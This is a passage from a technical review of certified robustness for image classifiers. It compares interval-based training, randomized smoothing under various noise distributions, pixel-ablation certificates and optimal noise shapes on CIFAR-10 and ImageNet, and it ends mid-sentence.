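Intervals don't account for how values depend on one another, so they become too wide, and the excess grows exponentially with network depth. Training can keep them narrow, but this lowers accuracy. When Mao and colleagues retuned the main methods under equal conditions, pure interval training at 2/255 gave an ordinary accuracy of 67.5% and a certified accuracy of 56.0%.

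Newer methods relax this pressure. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of two losses:

loss = (1 − τ) · (loss on an adversarial example) + τ · (worst-case loss according to the intervals)

The adversarial example underestimates the true worst case and the intervals overestimate it. Their average is not a valid bound, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training. The verifier uses tighter bounds than plain intervals, and when it cannot settle a case, it splits the case into smaller ones. In the retuned comparison, MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 64.4% at 2/255 and 35.4% at 8/255.

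Even with a good verifier, networks still need to be trained for certification. Mao and colleagues also trained a network on adversarial examples alone. It withstood attacks of size 2/255 on 72.4% of test pictures, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each.

Two papers from 2026 use such a network as a teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma) trains a second network to imitate the teacher's internal features while keeping its own intervals narrow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma) has the second network imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead. Its method, AD-CERT, certifies 65.1% at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255.

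The gains since 2020 are substantial at 2/255, but the newer techniques add almost nothing at 8/255, where pure interval training already reached 35.3%. De Palma suspects that networks built from ReLUs, the usual units that replace negative values with zero, may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

SortNet, from Zhang and colleagues, does better at 8/255 by using a different kind of unit. It builds on l-infinity distance networks, in which each unit computes the l-infinity distance between its inputs and a stored list of numbers instead of a weighted sum. If each input changes by at most r, this distance also changes by at most r. The same limit holds through every layer, so no class score can move by more than r. The prediction is therefore safe if the winning class leads by more than 2r, which a single pass through the network can check. SortNet certifies 40.4% at 8/255 but only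 56.9% at 2/255.

### Where the ranking changes

The CIFAR-10 results compare as follows. The entries for diffusion denoising, and the SmoothAdv entry at 8/255, are conversions of published l2 results.

| Method | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with SmoothAdv | 60.8% | 24% |
| Smoothing with TRADES | 62.6% | not reported |
| Smoothing with diffusion denoising | at least 65.5% | below 35.5% |
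| MTL-IBP | 64.4% | 35.4% |
| AD-CERT | 65.1% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 56.9% | 40.4% |

At 2/255, smoothing with a diffusion model is narrowly ahead, and its ordinary accuracy is 91%, compared with 79% for AD-CERT. But it uses a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million, pretrained on a large collection of other images. AD-CERT uses a seven-layer network and no outside data. Among the methods in the table that train only on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads smoothing by 2.5 percentage points, whereas smoothing was ahead in 2020.

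At 8/255 the deterministic methods are clearly ahead of the measured smoothing result, and SortNet is first. At this larger budget, smoothing needs a noise level of at least 0.46, and in practice considerably more, which makes small pictures hard to recognise. SortNet doesn't lead on every dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 64 by 64 pixel pictures in 200 classes, it certifies 18.2% at 1/255, while AD-CERT certifies 28.2%.

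The conversion weakens deterministic l2 certificates just as much. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents BRONet, a network that limits how much its scores can change per unit of Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 42.5% of pictures at an l2 radius of 0.42, slightly less than the 0.43 needed to cover l-infinity changes of 2/255. When the researchers attacked the same network with l-infinity changes of that size, it still classified 68.8% of pictures correctly.

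More than a quarter of the test pictures therefore withstood the attack without receiving a certificate. A stronger attack may succeed on some of them, but the gap suggests that the converted radius understates this network's protection at 2/255. At 8/255 the network itself is weak, since only 21.0% of the pictures withstood the attack.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, smoothing has the advantage of working on images of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels. De Palma uses images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and certifies 14.1% of them at 1/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 28.6%. At an l2 radius of 1.5, which guarantees an l-infinity radius just short of 1/255, Carlini and colleagues certify 38.1%, and DRT, which trains an ensemble of smoothed networks, certifies 39.8%.

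The comparison is uneven. Shrinking a picture discards detail, and De Palma's seven-layer network is much smaller than the 305-million-parameter classifier and 552-million-parameter diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues combine. But at 1/255, the smaller pictures would need an l2 radius of only 0.43, against 1.52 at full size. Smoothing's ability to use very large networks more than makes up for the larger radius needed at this perturbation size.

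The lead at larger radii has little practical use. At an l2 radius of 3.0, just below the radius that 2/255 requires, certified accuracy is 23.4% for DRT, 20% for SmoothAdv and 13.1% for diffusion denoising. SmoothAdv still certifies 17% at radius 3.5, so its certified accuracy at 2/255 lies between 17% and 20%. These radii are all far below the 12.2 that 8/255 requires.

The best-known ImageNet result from Carlini and colleagues is 71.1% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5. Converted to l-infinity, that radius covers a change of one third of an intensity level per value. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so an attacker who alters every value in such a file always exceeds the radius. The certificate still covers larger changes to a few pixels.

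### What the guarantees assume and cost

A smoothing certificate places no conditions on the network but has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates for networks with billions of parameters, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing where a guarantee must be absolute. Sampling is also still slow. The system of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 CIFAR-10 images a second on one A100 graphics processor, so the 100,000 noisy copies needed for a single certificate take about two minutes. Ordinary predictions also require a vote over noisy copies.

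The deterministic methods certify the network itself, which then predicts in one pass. They restrict the network's training and architecture, and the verifier can be slow. De Palma allows the verifier up to 600 seconds per picture, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. SortNet avoids the verifier's search but requires its special units throughout the network.

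These computing requirements are hard to compare fairly. Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing needs only enough memory to hold the model and can spread the noisy copies of an input over any number of processors, whereas propagating bounds through a large network takes a lot of memory. The main verification contest, VNN-COMP, measures running times under equal conditions, but only for interval-type methods.

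Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of the computation that sampling requires. They run the network once, treat its feature layers as linear near the picture, and calculate how noise would spread the class scores. They then approximate the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, and sample from it. A CIFAR-10 certificate takes 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8. For l-infinity, they plot certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at noise levels from 0.12 to 1.00, and describe the radii as inherently small.

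Those curves do not belong in the ranking above, because the smoothing theorem needs a lower bound on the true p_A and these samples bound only an approximation of it. A linear approximation is reliable for small changes, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of about 28. Lin and colleagues bound the error of the Dirichlet step under certain conditions, but not the error of the linear step.

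In their own comparison, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 certifies 8.4% accuracy at radius zero for a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, while their method reports 85.4%. On ImageNet the figures are 0.4% and 67.0%. Sampling measures the smoothed classifier directly, so most of the accuracy their method reports cannot be a guarantee about that classifier.

### Certificates and real attackers

A real attacker can choose the norm. Cullen and colleagues warn that a certificate in one norm can give a false sense of security when the attack uses another, and that many certified regions are too small to rule out adversarial changes that people cannot see.

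An attack outside the certified region may still fail, as the BRONet results at 2/255 show. Cullen and colleagues accept that even a partial guarantee improves security, but argue that users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protective measures. They recommend designing certificates for the threat model that matters in each application, or covering several norms at once. An earlier attempt to combine certificates enlarged the protected region but still worked only in l2.

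## Which noise works against l1 attacks and against changes to a few pixels?

An l2 radius certified with Gaussian noise also holds, unchanged, in the l1 norm and every other lp norm with p below 2. Uniform noise certifies many more pictures than Gaussian noise does against l1 attacks, and deleting most of the pixels at random better protects a picture against an attacker who completely rewrites a few of them.

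An l1 budget of 1 lets an attacker turn one value from black to white, or move 255 values by one intensity level each. Brightening a whole picture by one level requires a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 590 on ImageNet. Published l1 results rarely go beyond a radius of 4, so they concern concentrated changes rather than brightness changes across the whole picture.

### The l1 radius of independent noise

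Suppose each value of the input receives an independent draw from the same distribution, symmetric about zero. Yang and colleagues proved that if the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, the certified l1 radius is

R = F⁻¹(p_A)

Here F is the cumulative distribution of the noise in one coordinate. For Gaussian noise the formula gives the familiar σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

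The proof divides the attack into tiny steps and bounds how much probability class A can lose at each one. This loss is a weighted sum of how much the step changes each value, so the most damaging step of a given l1 length changes only one value. The least robust classifier therefore depends on a single value of the picture and returns A when that value is below a threshold. The radius is tight, as in the Gaussian case.

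The noises differ in how fast p_A can fall. At σ = 1, uniform noise allows a loss of 0.29 per unit of l1 distance, whatever p_A is. With Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak and long tails, the rate is 0.71 at p_A = 0.5 but only 0.014 at p_A = 0.99. The Gaussian rates are 0.40 and 0.027. Adding up the steps gives

uniform: R = √3 · σ · (2p_A − 1)

Laplace: R = (σ/√2) · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p_A)) )

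The radii, in multiples of σ, are:

| p_A | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Laplace | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1.14 | 1.63 | 2.77 | 4.39 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a p_A of about 0.93 and the smallest above about 0.94. It cannot certify more than √3 · σ, which is half the width of the distribution. When 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 3.8σ and Laplace noise 6.3σ. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) derived the uniform radius as a warm-up example in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* and called it "inadequate" because of this limit.

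### Why uniform noise wins in practice

Experiments did not bear out that judgement. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers at many noise levels and took the best certified accuracy at each radius. They compared uniform noise with the previous best method, the Laplace certificate that Teng, Lee and Yuan published in 2019:

| Images and noise | l1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
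| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

Stability training penalises the network for giving different outputs on a picture and its noisy copy. It helps most at large radii, but uniform noise outperforms the alternatives even without it.

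One can certify a given radius with modest noise and a p_A near 1, or with heavy noise and a moderate p_A. Uniform noise suits the second approach. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, repeated the uniform experiments on CIFAR-10 and listed the best noise level for each radius. With ordinary noise training, the best σ was 1.0 for radius 1.0, 1.75 for radius 2.0 and 3.5 for radius 4.0, so the radius was only slightly larger than σ, if at all. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 1.0 requires a p_A of 0.79 with uniform noise, 0.84 with Gaussian noise and 0.88 with Laplace noise.

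Nearly unanimous votes are uncommon at such noise levels. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with Gaussian noise at σ = 1, p_A reached 0.93 for fewer than a third of the pictures whose correct class had a p_A above one half. So most pictures that can be certified have a p_A in the range where the uniform formula gives the largest radius.

Pictures also seem easier to classify under uniform noise. In Levine and Feizi's repetition at σ = 1, 58% of the pictures had a p_A of at least 0.79, a larger share than reached even 0.5 under Gaussian noise of the same level. The experiments were separate, so the noise may not account for the whole gap, but the sharp edges of the uniform distribution are a likely explanation. At σ = 1 the noise runs from −1.73 to 1.73. A noisy value of 2.5 can only come from a pixel value of at least 0.77, so the pixel must have been bright. Any noisy value between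 −0.73 and 1.73 is equally likely for every original value and so gives no information about the pixel. About 29% of the noisy values fall outside this band, and a network can learn to rely on them.

Yang and colleagues also tried other noise distributions whose level sets are cubes, the best shape against l1 attacks according to their theory. These performed about as well as uniform noise. The method still certifies a useful share of pictures at l1 radii of the same order of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as expected from formulas that do not depend on the dimension d. The advantage is specific to l1, since uniform noise does badly against lp attacks with p above 1.

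### Splitting noise and exact votes

As uniform noise grows, fewer noisy values carry information about the picture. At σ = 3.5, about 92% of them fall between −5.06 and 6.06, where they carry none, and the base classifier has to learn to ignore that whole range. Levine and Feizi replaced this noise with splitting noise, which turns all the uninformative values into a single shade of grey.

Call the half-width of the corresponding uniform noise λ, so that λ = √3 · σ. For each pixel value, the method draws a split point s between 0 and 2λ. If s is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the method replaces the value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. If s is above 1, the value becomes 0.5. (Below λ = 0.5, a range can have several splits, but the argument is the same.)

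With λ = 1, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.3, the midpoint of the lower part, when the split is at 0.6. It becomes 0.6 when the split is at 0.2, and 0.5 when the split is at 1.4. If an attacker raises the value from 0.3 to 0.4, the result changes only when the split falls between those two numbers, which happens with probability 0.1/2, or 5%.

For a change δ to the whole picture, the probability that any value comes out differently is at most the sum of these probabilities:

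|δ₁|/2λ + |δ₂|/2λ + … + |δ_d|/2λ = ‖δ‖₁ / 2λ

No class probability can change by more than ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). The top class's probability can fall by that amount while the runner-up's rises equally, so the prediction is safe as long as ‖δ‖₁ is below λ · (p_A − p_B).

The bound holds even if the split points depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Levine and Feizi therefore draw only one random number per copy. To get each pixel's split point, they add a fixed offset for that pixel to this number and wrap round at 2λ. They choose the offsets once, when they train the classifier. Without the offsets, all values would turn grey together in 92% of copies at σ = 3.5.

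Image files store only 256 levels, so only a limited number of split positions matter. The classifier can try them all and count the votes exactly. At σ = 3.5, this takes about 3,090 runs instead of 100,000 and cuts the time per CIFAR-10 picture from 13.44 seconds to 0.41. The guarantee has no chance of error, provided the altered picture uses the same 256 levels.

This shortcut does not work with ordinary uniform noise. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample in which the input has two values, (0.8, 0.2), and the classifier returns A if the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. If both values receive the same noise, their difference stays at 0.6, so p_A is 1. An attack of l1 size 0.4 can change the input to (0.6, 0.4), which reduces p_A to 0. Independent noise of the same width would limit the drop to 0.4.

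Exact counting helps with accuracy as well as speed. Sampled certificates usually need a p_A above one half, but with exact probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the top two classes at σ = 3.5, splitting noise still certifies a radius of 1.8. On CIFAR-10, the better of the two training methods at each radius gave:

| l1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, sampled | 71% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 27% |
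| Splitting noise, exact | 72% | 63% | 51% | 43% | 36% |

To find out why splitting noise did better than uniform noise, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent draws and ordinary sampling. At medium noise levels, this version did about as well as uniform noise, so the gain came from exact counting. At high noise levels, most of the gain came from the single grey value. Putting a denoising network in front of the uniform-noise classifier did not close the gap.

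### The limited range of a pixel

The l1 certificates above also guard against perturbed inputs that are not valid images. The worst case for an l1 budget of 4 adds 4 to a single value, but pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derived formulas that exclude images outside this range. These formulas give significantly larger l1 certificates without changing the classifier or the noise.

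With uniform noise at σ = 3.5 and p_A = 0.83, the usual radius is 4.0, but it grows to about 4.7 if no value can move by more than 1. An attacker with a budget of 4 then has to spread it over at least four values, so the noise around the original and the altered picture overlaps slightly more than if one value moved by 4. The real range is tighter still, because a mid-grey value can move by only 0.5 in either direction.

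In 2026, Lin and colleagues reported far higher l1 figures for Laplace noise on CIFAR-10, 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0. Their figures for sampled uniform noise are 69.8% and 29.2% at the same radii. The Laplace figures depend on the same linear approximation as their l-infinity results, so they do not belong in the tables above.

### Deleting pixels at random

These certificates are little use against an attacker who can rewrite a few pixels completely. Rewriting seven colour pixels can change 21 values by 1 each, for an l1 norm of 21 and an l2 norm of 4.6. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) handles such l0 attacks by deleting pixels instead of adding noise to them. Each copy of the image keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of N and marks the rest as missing. A colour pixel counts as one unit however many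 of its three values change, so N is a third of d, or 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and 50,176 for ImageNet.

If an attacker alters r pixels, a copy changes only when it contains at least one of them. The probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of N. All other copies are the same before and after the attack and receive the same class. The probability of class A can therefore fall by at most Δ, and the prediction is safe if p_A − Δ is above one half. With 75 of the 1,024 pixels kept, the requirements are:

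| Altered pixels | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a copy contains one | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.497 | 0.53 |
| p_A needed | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.997 | impossible |

Keeping fewer pixels lowers Δ but makes the picture harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, where the same network without smoothing is 93% accurate, Levine and Feizi found:

| Pixels kept | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
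|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 68% | 74% | 78% | 81% | 85% |
| Median certified number of altered pixels | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Misclassified pictures are included in the median as having no certificate. Each certificate has a 5% chance of error, compared with the usual 0.1%. The base classifier also overfitted. With 75 pixels kept, it was right on 99% of its training copies but only 74% of test copies, so better training might raise p_A considerably.

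On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the best setting certified a median of 8 altered pixels. An attack on 275 of the images needed to alter a median of 31 pixels. The best earlier defence, which offered no certificate, had withstood a median of 22 against the same attack.

A sticker on a stop sign is an l0 attack whose altered pixels are all next to each other, but ablation does not exploit this grouping. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) tested ablation against patches of 5 by 5 pixels on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was 13% when each copy of the image kept 25 pixels. It was zero when each copy kept 50 or more, because a copy then had at least a 72% chance of containing an altered pixel. A defence built for patches can choose which pixels each copy keeps so that any one patch affects only a limited share of the copies.

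### Replacing values instead of deleting them

Lee and colleagues obtained an l0 certificate in a different way, by keeping each value with a fixed probability and otherwise changing it to another level at random. The probability of a noisy picture then depends only on how many of its values differ from the original. To find the least robust classifier, they group the noisy pictures by the number of values that differ from the clean picture and the number that differ from the altered one. The ratio in the Neyman-Pearson argument is constant within each group, so ranking the groups by it gives a tight certificate.

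Suppose each value stays with probability 0.1, and the attacker alters one of them. A noisy copy shows the old value with probability 0.1 before the attack and about 0.004 after it. The probability of class A can fall by the difference, about 0.096, so p_A must be at least 0.596. Ablation has the same requirement when it keeps 9.6% of the values.

Ablation marks the pixels it deletes, whereas a randomly replaced value can't be told apart from an original one. For ImageNet-sized pictures with evenly distributed values, Levine and Feizi calculated that an ablated copy carries 116,168 bits of information about the original and a randomly replaced copy about 50,590. In the experiments, ablation certified a median of 8 altered pixels on MNIST against 4 for random replacement, and 16 against 1 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gap is wider than these figures suggest, because Lee and colleagues, who used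 random replacement, count each colour value separately, so their median picture tolerates a change to only one colour value of one pixel.

Later l0 certificates do not need sampling. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) presents a deterministic classifier, Box-NN, that outperforms random ablation for most radii on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, but is somewhat less accurate on unperturbed images.

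### What larger pictures require

The l1 radius depends only on σ and p_A, so nothing has to change as pictures grow. The l0 guarantee depends on the share of pixels kept, k/N, because Δ is close to 1 − (1 − k/N)^r when r is small compared with N. In a larger picture, k can therefore grow in proportion to N and the guarantee will still tolerate about the same number of altered pixels. Keeping 7.3% of the pixels, which is 75 on CIFAR-10 and about 3,675 on ImageNet, allows at most 9 alterations on either dataset.

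A larger picture may remain recognisable from a smaller share of its pixels, and then the guarantee grows. Levine and Feizi tested this on 400 ImageNet pictures:

| Pixels kept | 500 (1%) | 1,000 (2%) | 2,000 (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Largest possible certificate | 69 | 34 | 17 |
| Median among correctly certified pictures | 63 | 33 | 16 |

The medians are close to the largest possible values, so the base classifier predicts the same class for nearly all noisy copies of most of these pictures. To certify more altered pixels, it would have to classify each picture from fewer pixels.

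An attacker who can change a fixed share of the image is harder to stop. The largest certificate is roughly 0.69 · N/k, where N is the number of pixels and k is the number kept, so tolerating changes to 1% of the pixels means keeping at most about 69 of them, regardless of image size.

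## Which shape of noise is best for a given norm?

The best noise has level sets that overlap as much as possible with their original position after an attack shifts them. These level sets are cubes for l1 attacks and balls for l2 attacks. For l-infinity attacks they are complicated polytopes, but in thousands of dimensions balls do almost as well, so changing the shape of the noise can improve only slightly on the Gaussian. Yang and colleagues developed this theory and two ways to calculate a certified radius for almost any noise.

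### The growth function

Suppose the base classifier returns the winning class on 90% of noisy copies. The other classes share a region of the input space with probability 0.1. An attack succeeds only if it raises the probability of that region to at least one half. The growth function gives the most that such a region can reach. For noise with distribution q, a starting probability p and a shift v, it is

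G(p, v) = the largest probability, after the noise shifts by v, of any region that had probability p before

The prediction is safe if G(1 − p_A, v) stays below one half for every shift v in the threat model. For Gaussian noise, the region that grows most is the half-space from the l2 proof. For other noises, the Neyman-Pearson lemma still identifies that region, but the region is usually too complicated in shape to measure directly.

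### The level set method

The first method cuts the Neyman-Pearson region into slices, one for each level set of the noise density. On the level set where the original density equals t, the slice contains the points where the shifted density is at least t/κ, for some fixed cut-off κ. These points lie inside a shifted copy of another level set. Adding up the slices over all t gives the probability of the region.

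If the level sets are spheres, each slice is the part of one sphere that lies inside another ball, and a standard formula gives its share of the sphere's surface. The calculation is then a one-dimensional integral over the distance from the centre. To find the p_A that a given radius requires, a computer adjusts κ until the region has probability one half after the shift, then calculates its probability before the shift, which is the largest share the other classes may have. The result depends only on the noise, so one table of radii works for every image and classifier.

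The method is exact, but it works only when the level sets are symmetric enough to identify the worst direction and measure the slices. Most shapes other than spheres and cubes are not symmetric enough.

### The differential method

The second method divides the attack into tiny steps, as in the l1 proof for independent noise. Let γ(p) be the fastest rate at which any region of probability p can gain probability, per unit of distance in the chosen norm, over all directions of attack. Raising the probability of the wrong classes from p to p + dp then takes a distance of at least dp/γ(p). To change the prediction, an attack has to raise it from 1 − p_A to one half, so the certified radius is at least

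R = ∫ dp / γ(p), with p running from 1 − p_A to 1/2

Finding γ(p) is another knapsack problem. For a given direction, we rank the points by how fast the density rises in that direction relative to its value, then add them to the region, highest first. If the threat model is a polytope, such as the l1 diamond or the l-infinity cube, we only need to check the directions towards its corners.

The differential method can give too small a radius, because it allows a different worst-case region at every step, whereas a real classifier keeps the same one. In practice the loss is negligible. When Yang and colleagues compared the differential and exact radii for noise whose density falls exponentially with Euclidean length, the differential radius was very slightly smaller in two and four dimensions and indistinguishable from the exact one in 32 and 1,024.

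### A worked example

Consider noise whose density depends only on its largest entry:

density proportional to exp( −max|x_i| / λ )

Its level sets are cubes, and λ sets its scale. The worst small l1 step changes a single value, say the first. This affects the density only at points where the first value is the largest in absolute terms, which is the case for one noise vector in d. At half of those points the density rises, at a relative rate of 1/λ. A region gains fastest if it contains all of them. They have a total probability of 1/(2d), so

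γ(p) = 1 / (2dλ), for every p from 1/(2d) to 1/2

The rate is constant, and the integral is simply

R = 2dλ · (p_A − 1/2)

The formula holds up to p_A = 1 − 1/(2d), which is 0.9998 on CIFAR-10. Above that, the radius grows logarithmically.

The factor d seems to promise larger radii for larger pictures, but λ is not the noise level. The standard deviation of one coordinate is σ when

λ = σ · √( 3 / ((d + 1)(d + 2)) ), or roughly √3 · σ / d

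The d cancels, and the radius becomes √3 · σ · (2p_A − 1), the same as for uniform noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, λ is 0.00028, and the l1 radius at p_A = 0.9 is 0.69. ImageNet has 49 times as many dimensions, but its λ is 49 times smaller, so the radius is still 0.69.

The two noises give similar certified radii because both lie close to the surface of the same cube. In 3,072 dimensions, the largest entry of the exponential noise is almost always within a few percent of √3 · σ, and the largest entry of uniform noise with the same σ is just below that value. Yang and colleagues found that, across many distributions, noises that concentrate near the same level set have almost the same certified radii, and that the shape of the level set matters more than how the density falls off.

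### The shape that loses least

The effect of shape is easiest to see when the noise is spread evenly over a solid body of volume 1. A small shift moves part of the noise outside the body's original position. The volume that moves out equals the length of the shift times the area of the body's shadow in that direction. No region's probability can increase by more than this, so the best body has small shadows in the directions the attacker can exploit.

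The rates of loss for three bodies in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, each for the worst attack of size 1 in the given norm, are:

| Body of volume 1 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |
| Ball | 1.6 | 1.6 | 91 |
| Diamond (cross-polytope) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 120 |

The cube is best against l1 attacks because they shift it perpendicular to one of its faces. An l-infinity attack shifts it along its long diagonal, where the loss is 34 times that of a ball. Comparing the shapes at equal noise level instead of equal volume changes the numbers but not the ranking.

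The best shape for the noise is a Wulff crystal. In 1901 the physicist George Wulff described the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy for a given volume, much as a soap bubble becomes round to minimise its surface area. Here the set of allowed attacks determines the energy. If that set has finitely many corners, the crystal is a zonotope, which is the set of all sums you can get by multiplying each corner's vector by its own number between 0 and 1 and adding the results.

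For l1, the corners lie on the coordinate axes, and the crystal is a cube. For l2, every point on the surface of the ball counts as a corner, and the crystal is a ball. For l-infinity, the corners are all 2^d vectors with entries +1 and −1, and the crystal is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces, in three. In higher dimensions it has no simpler description than the zonotope of those vectors, and it is hard to sample from.

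The proof that the crystal is optimal starts from the fact that a body's loss in its worst direction is at least its average loss over all corners. That average is a surface energy of the kind Wulff studied, so the crystal has the lowest average of any body of the same volume. By symmetry, the crystal's loss is the same at every corner, so its worst loss equals its average, and no other body of that volume has a smaller worst loss.

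### How close a ball comes to the l-infinity optimum

A ball is nearly as good as the l-infinity crystal, so there is no need to sample from the crystal. Yang and colleagues showed that in any number of dimensions the crystal fits inside a ball of radius 1 and contains a ball of radius 1/√2, so in thousands of dimensions a ball loses probability at most about 13% faster than a crystal of the same volume. Their heuristic estimate of the crystal's loss, which they partly checked numerically, suggests that this gap vanishes as d grows. The gap between the crystal and the cube or the diamond does not vanish.

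The crystal's loss still grows with √d, like the ball's. The same paper proves that no choice of noise avoids this dependence on dimension if the certificate uses only class probabilities.

Noise distributions with spherical level sets differ only in how the length of the noise is distributed. Yang and colleagues derived a lower bound on the growth rate at p = 1/2 for any such noise with a given average length. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian's rate exceeds this bound by less than 0.02%.

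### What the optimality theorem covers

The theorem extends from solid bodies to noises with a varying density. Among all symmetric noises whose level sets enclose the same volumes, the noise with crystal-shaped level sets has the lowest growth rate at p = 1/2. This makes it the best noise for inputs whose p_A is just above one half, which are the hardest to certify.

The ranking can change for other inputs, as it does for uniform noise against l1 attacks when p_A is close to 1. Fixing the volumes also controls the noise level only indirectly.

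The theorem also doesn't cover how well a network can classify noisy pictures, although certified accuracy depends heavily on this. Yang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise at the same level. A simple fully connected network was equally accurate under all three. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was much more accurate under uniform noise, and the advantage was even larger for a Wide ResNet, a more modern one.

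They then rotated the noise in the 3,072-dimensional input space, so that the sides of the cube no longer lined up with individual pixel values, and the advantage disappeared. When they rotated the pictures instead, the advantage shrank but remained. The benefit of uniform noise therefore depends partly on how the noise suits the network and the pictures. The certificate no longer holds for rotated noise, so this experiment measured only training and test accuracy.

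### Experiments for l2 and l-infinity

Yang and colleagues compared the shapes on CIFAR-10 in the same way as for l1, at noise levels from 0.15 to 1.5, and up to 3.5 for cubes.

Uniform noise in a ball and two tuned families of spherical noise, one with exponential tails and one with power-law tails, matched the Gaussian against l2 attacks. The theory predicts this tie because, in high dimensions, nearly all the noise from these distributions lies in the same thin shell. Noises that did not concentrate in a shell gave smaller certified radii at the same σ.

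For l-infinity, spherical noise certified more pictures than cubes or cross-polytopes. The formulas of Yang and colleagues explain why. At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, they give these l-infinity radii, in intensity levels out of 255:

| Noise | Level sets | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Spheres | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| Laplace | Cross-polytopes | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| Exponential in the largest entry | Cubes | 0.12 | 0.0024 |
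| Uniform | Cubes | 0.07 | 0.0015 |

The Gaussian and Laplace radii shrink in proportion to 1/√d and differ only by a constant factor. The radii of the cubical noises shrink in proportion to 1/d, which makes these noises the worst choice in the table, even though the set of attacks is also a cube.

### Certificates from divergences

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues proposed an earlier general method in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020). It uses f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. The method first calculates how far an allowed attack can move the noise distribution by one or more of these measures. It then finds the least favourable distribution within that distance, which is an easy optimisation problem. This distribution need not be a shifted copy of the noise, so the certificate may guard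 against distributions that no attack can produce.

With a suitable set of divergences, the version that uses only class probabilities is as tight as the Neyman-Pearson argument. But those divergences are hard to calculate, and Dvijotham and colleagues used them only for Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues found that the radii for other noises were too small, and got better l1 results from Laplace noise with the same training.

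The first step also requires a separate calculation for each pair of noise and norm. According to Yang and colleagues, the method covered noise of the form exp(−‖x‖_p) only against attacks in the same norm. For l-infinity attacks, this means noise with cubical level sets, which gives very small radii in high dimensions. The differential method can handle Laplace noise against l-infinity attacks, but the resulting radius is only about 71% of the Gaussian radius.

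In *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees*, Hayes (2020) also studied how the choice of divergence affects the guarantee and how different noises protect against different threat models.

### Noise concentrated near the centre

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, treat the search for the least robust classifier as a constrained optimisation problem. A Lagrange multiplier μ turns the constraint on p_A into a penalty, which leads to a lower bound on the winning class's probability after an attack:

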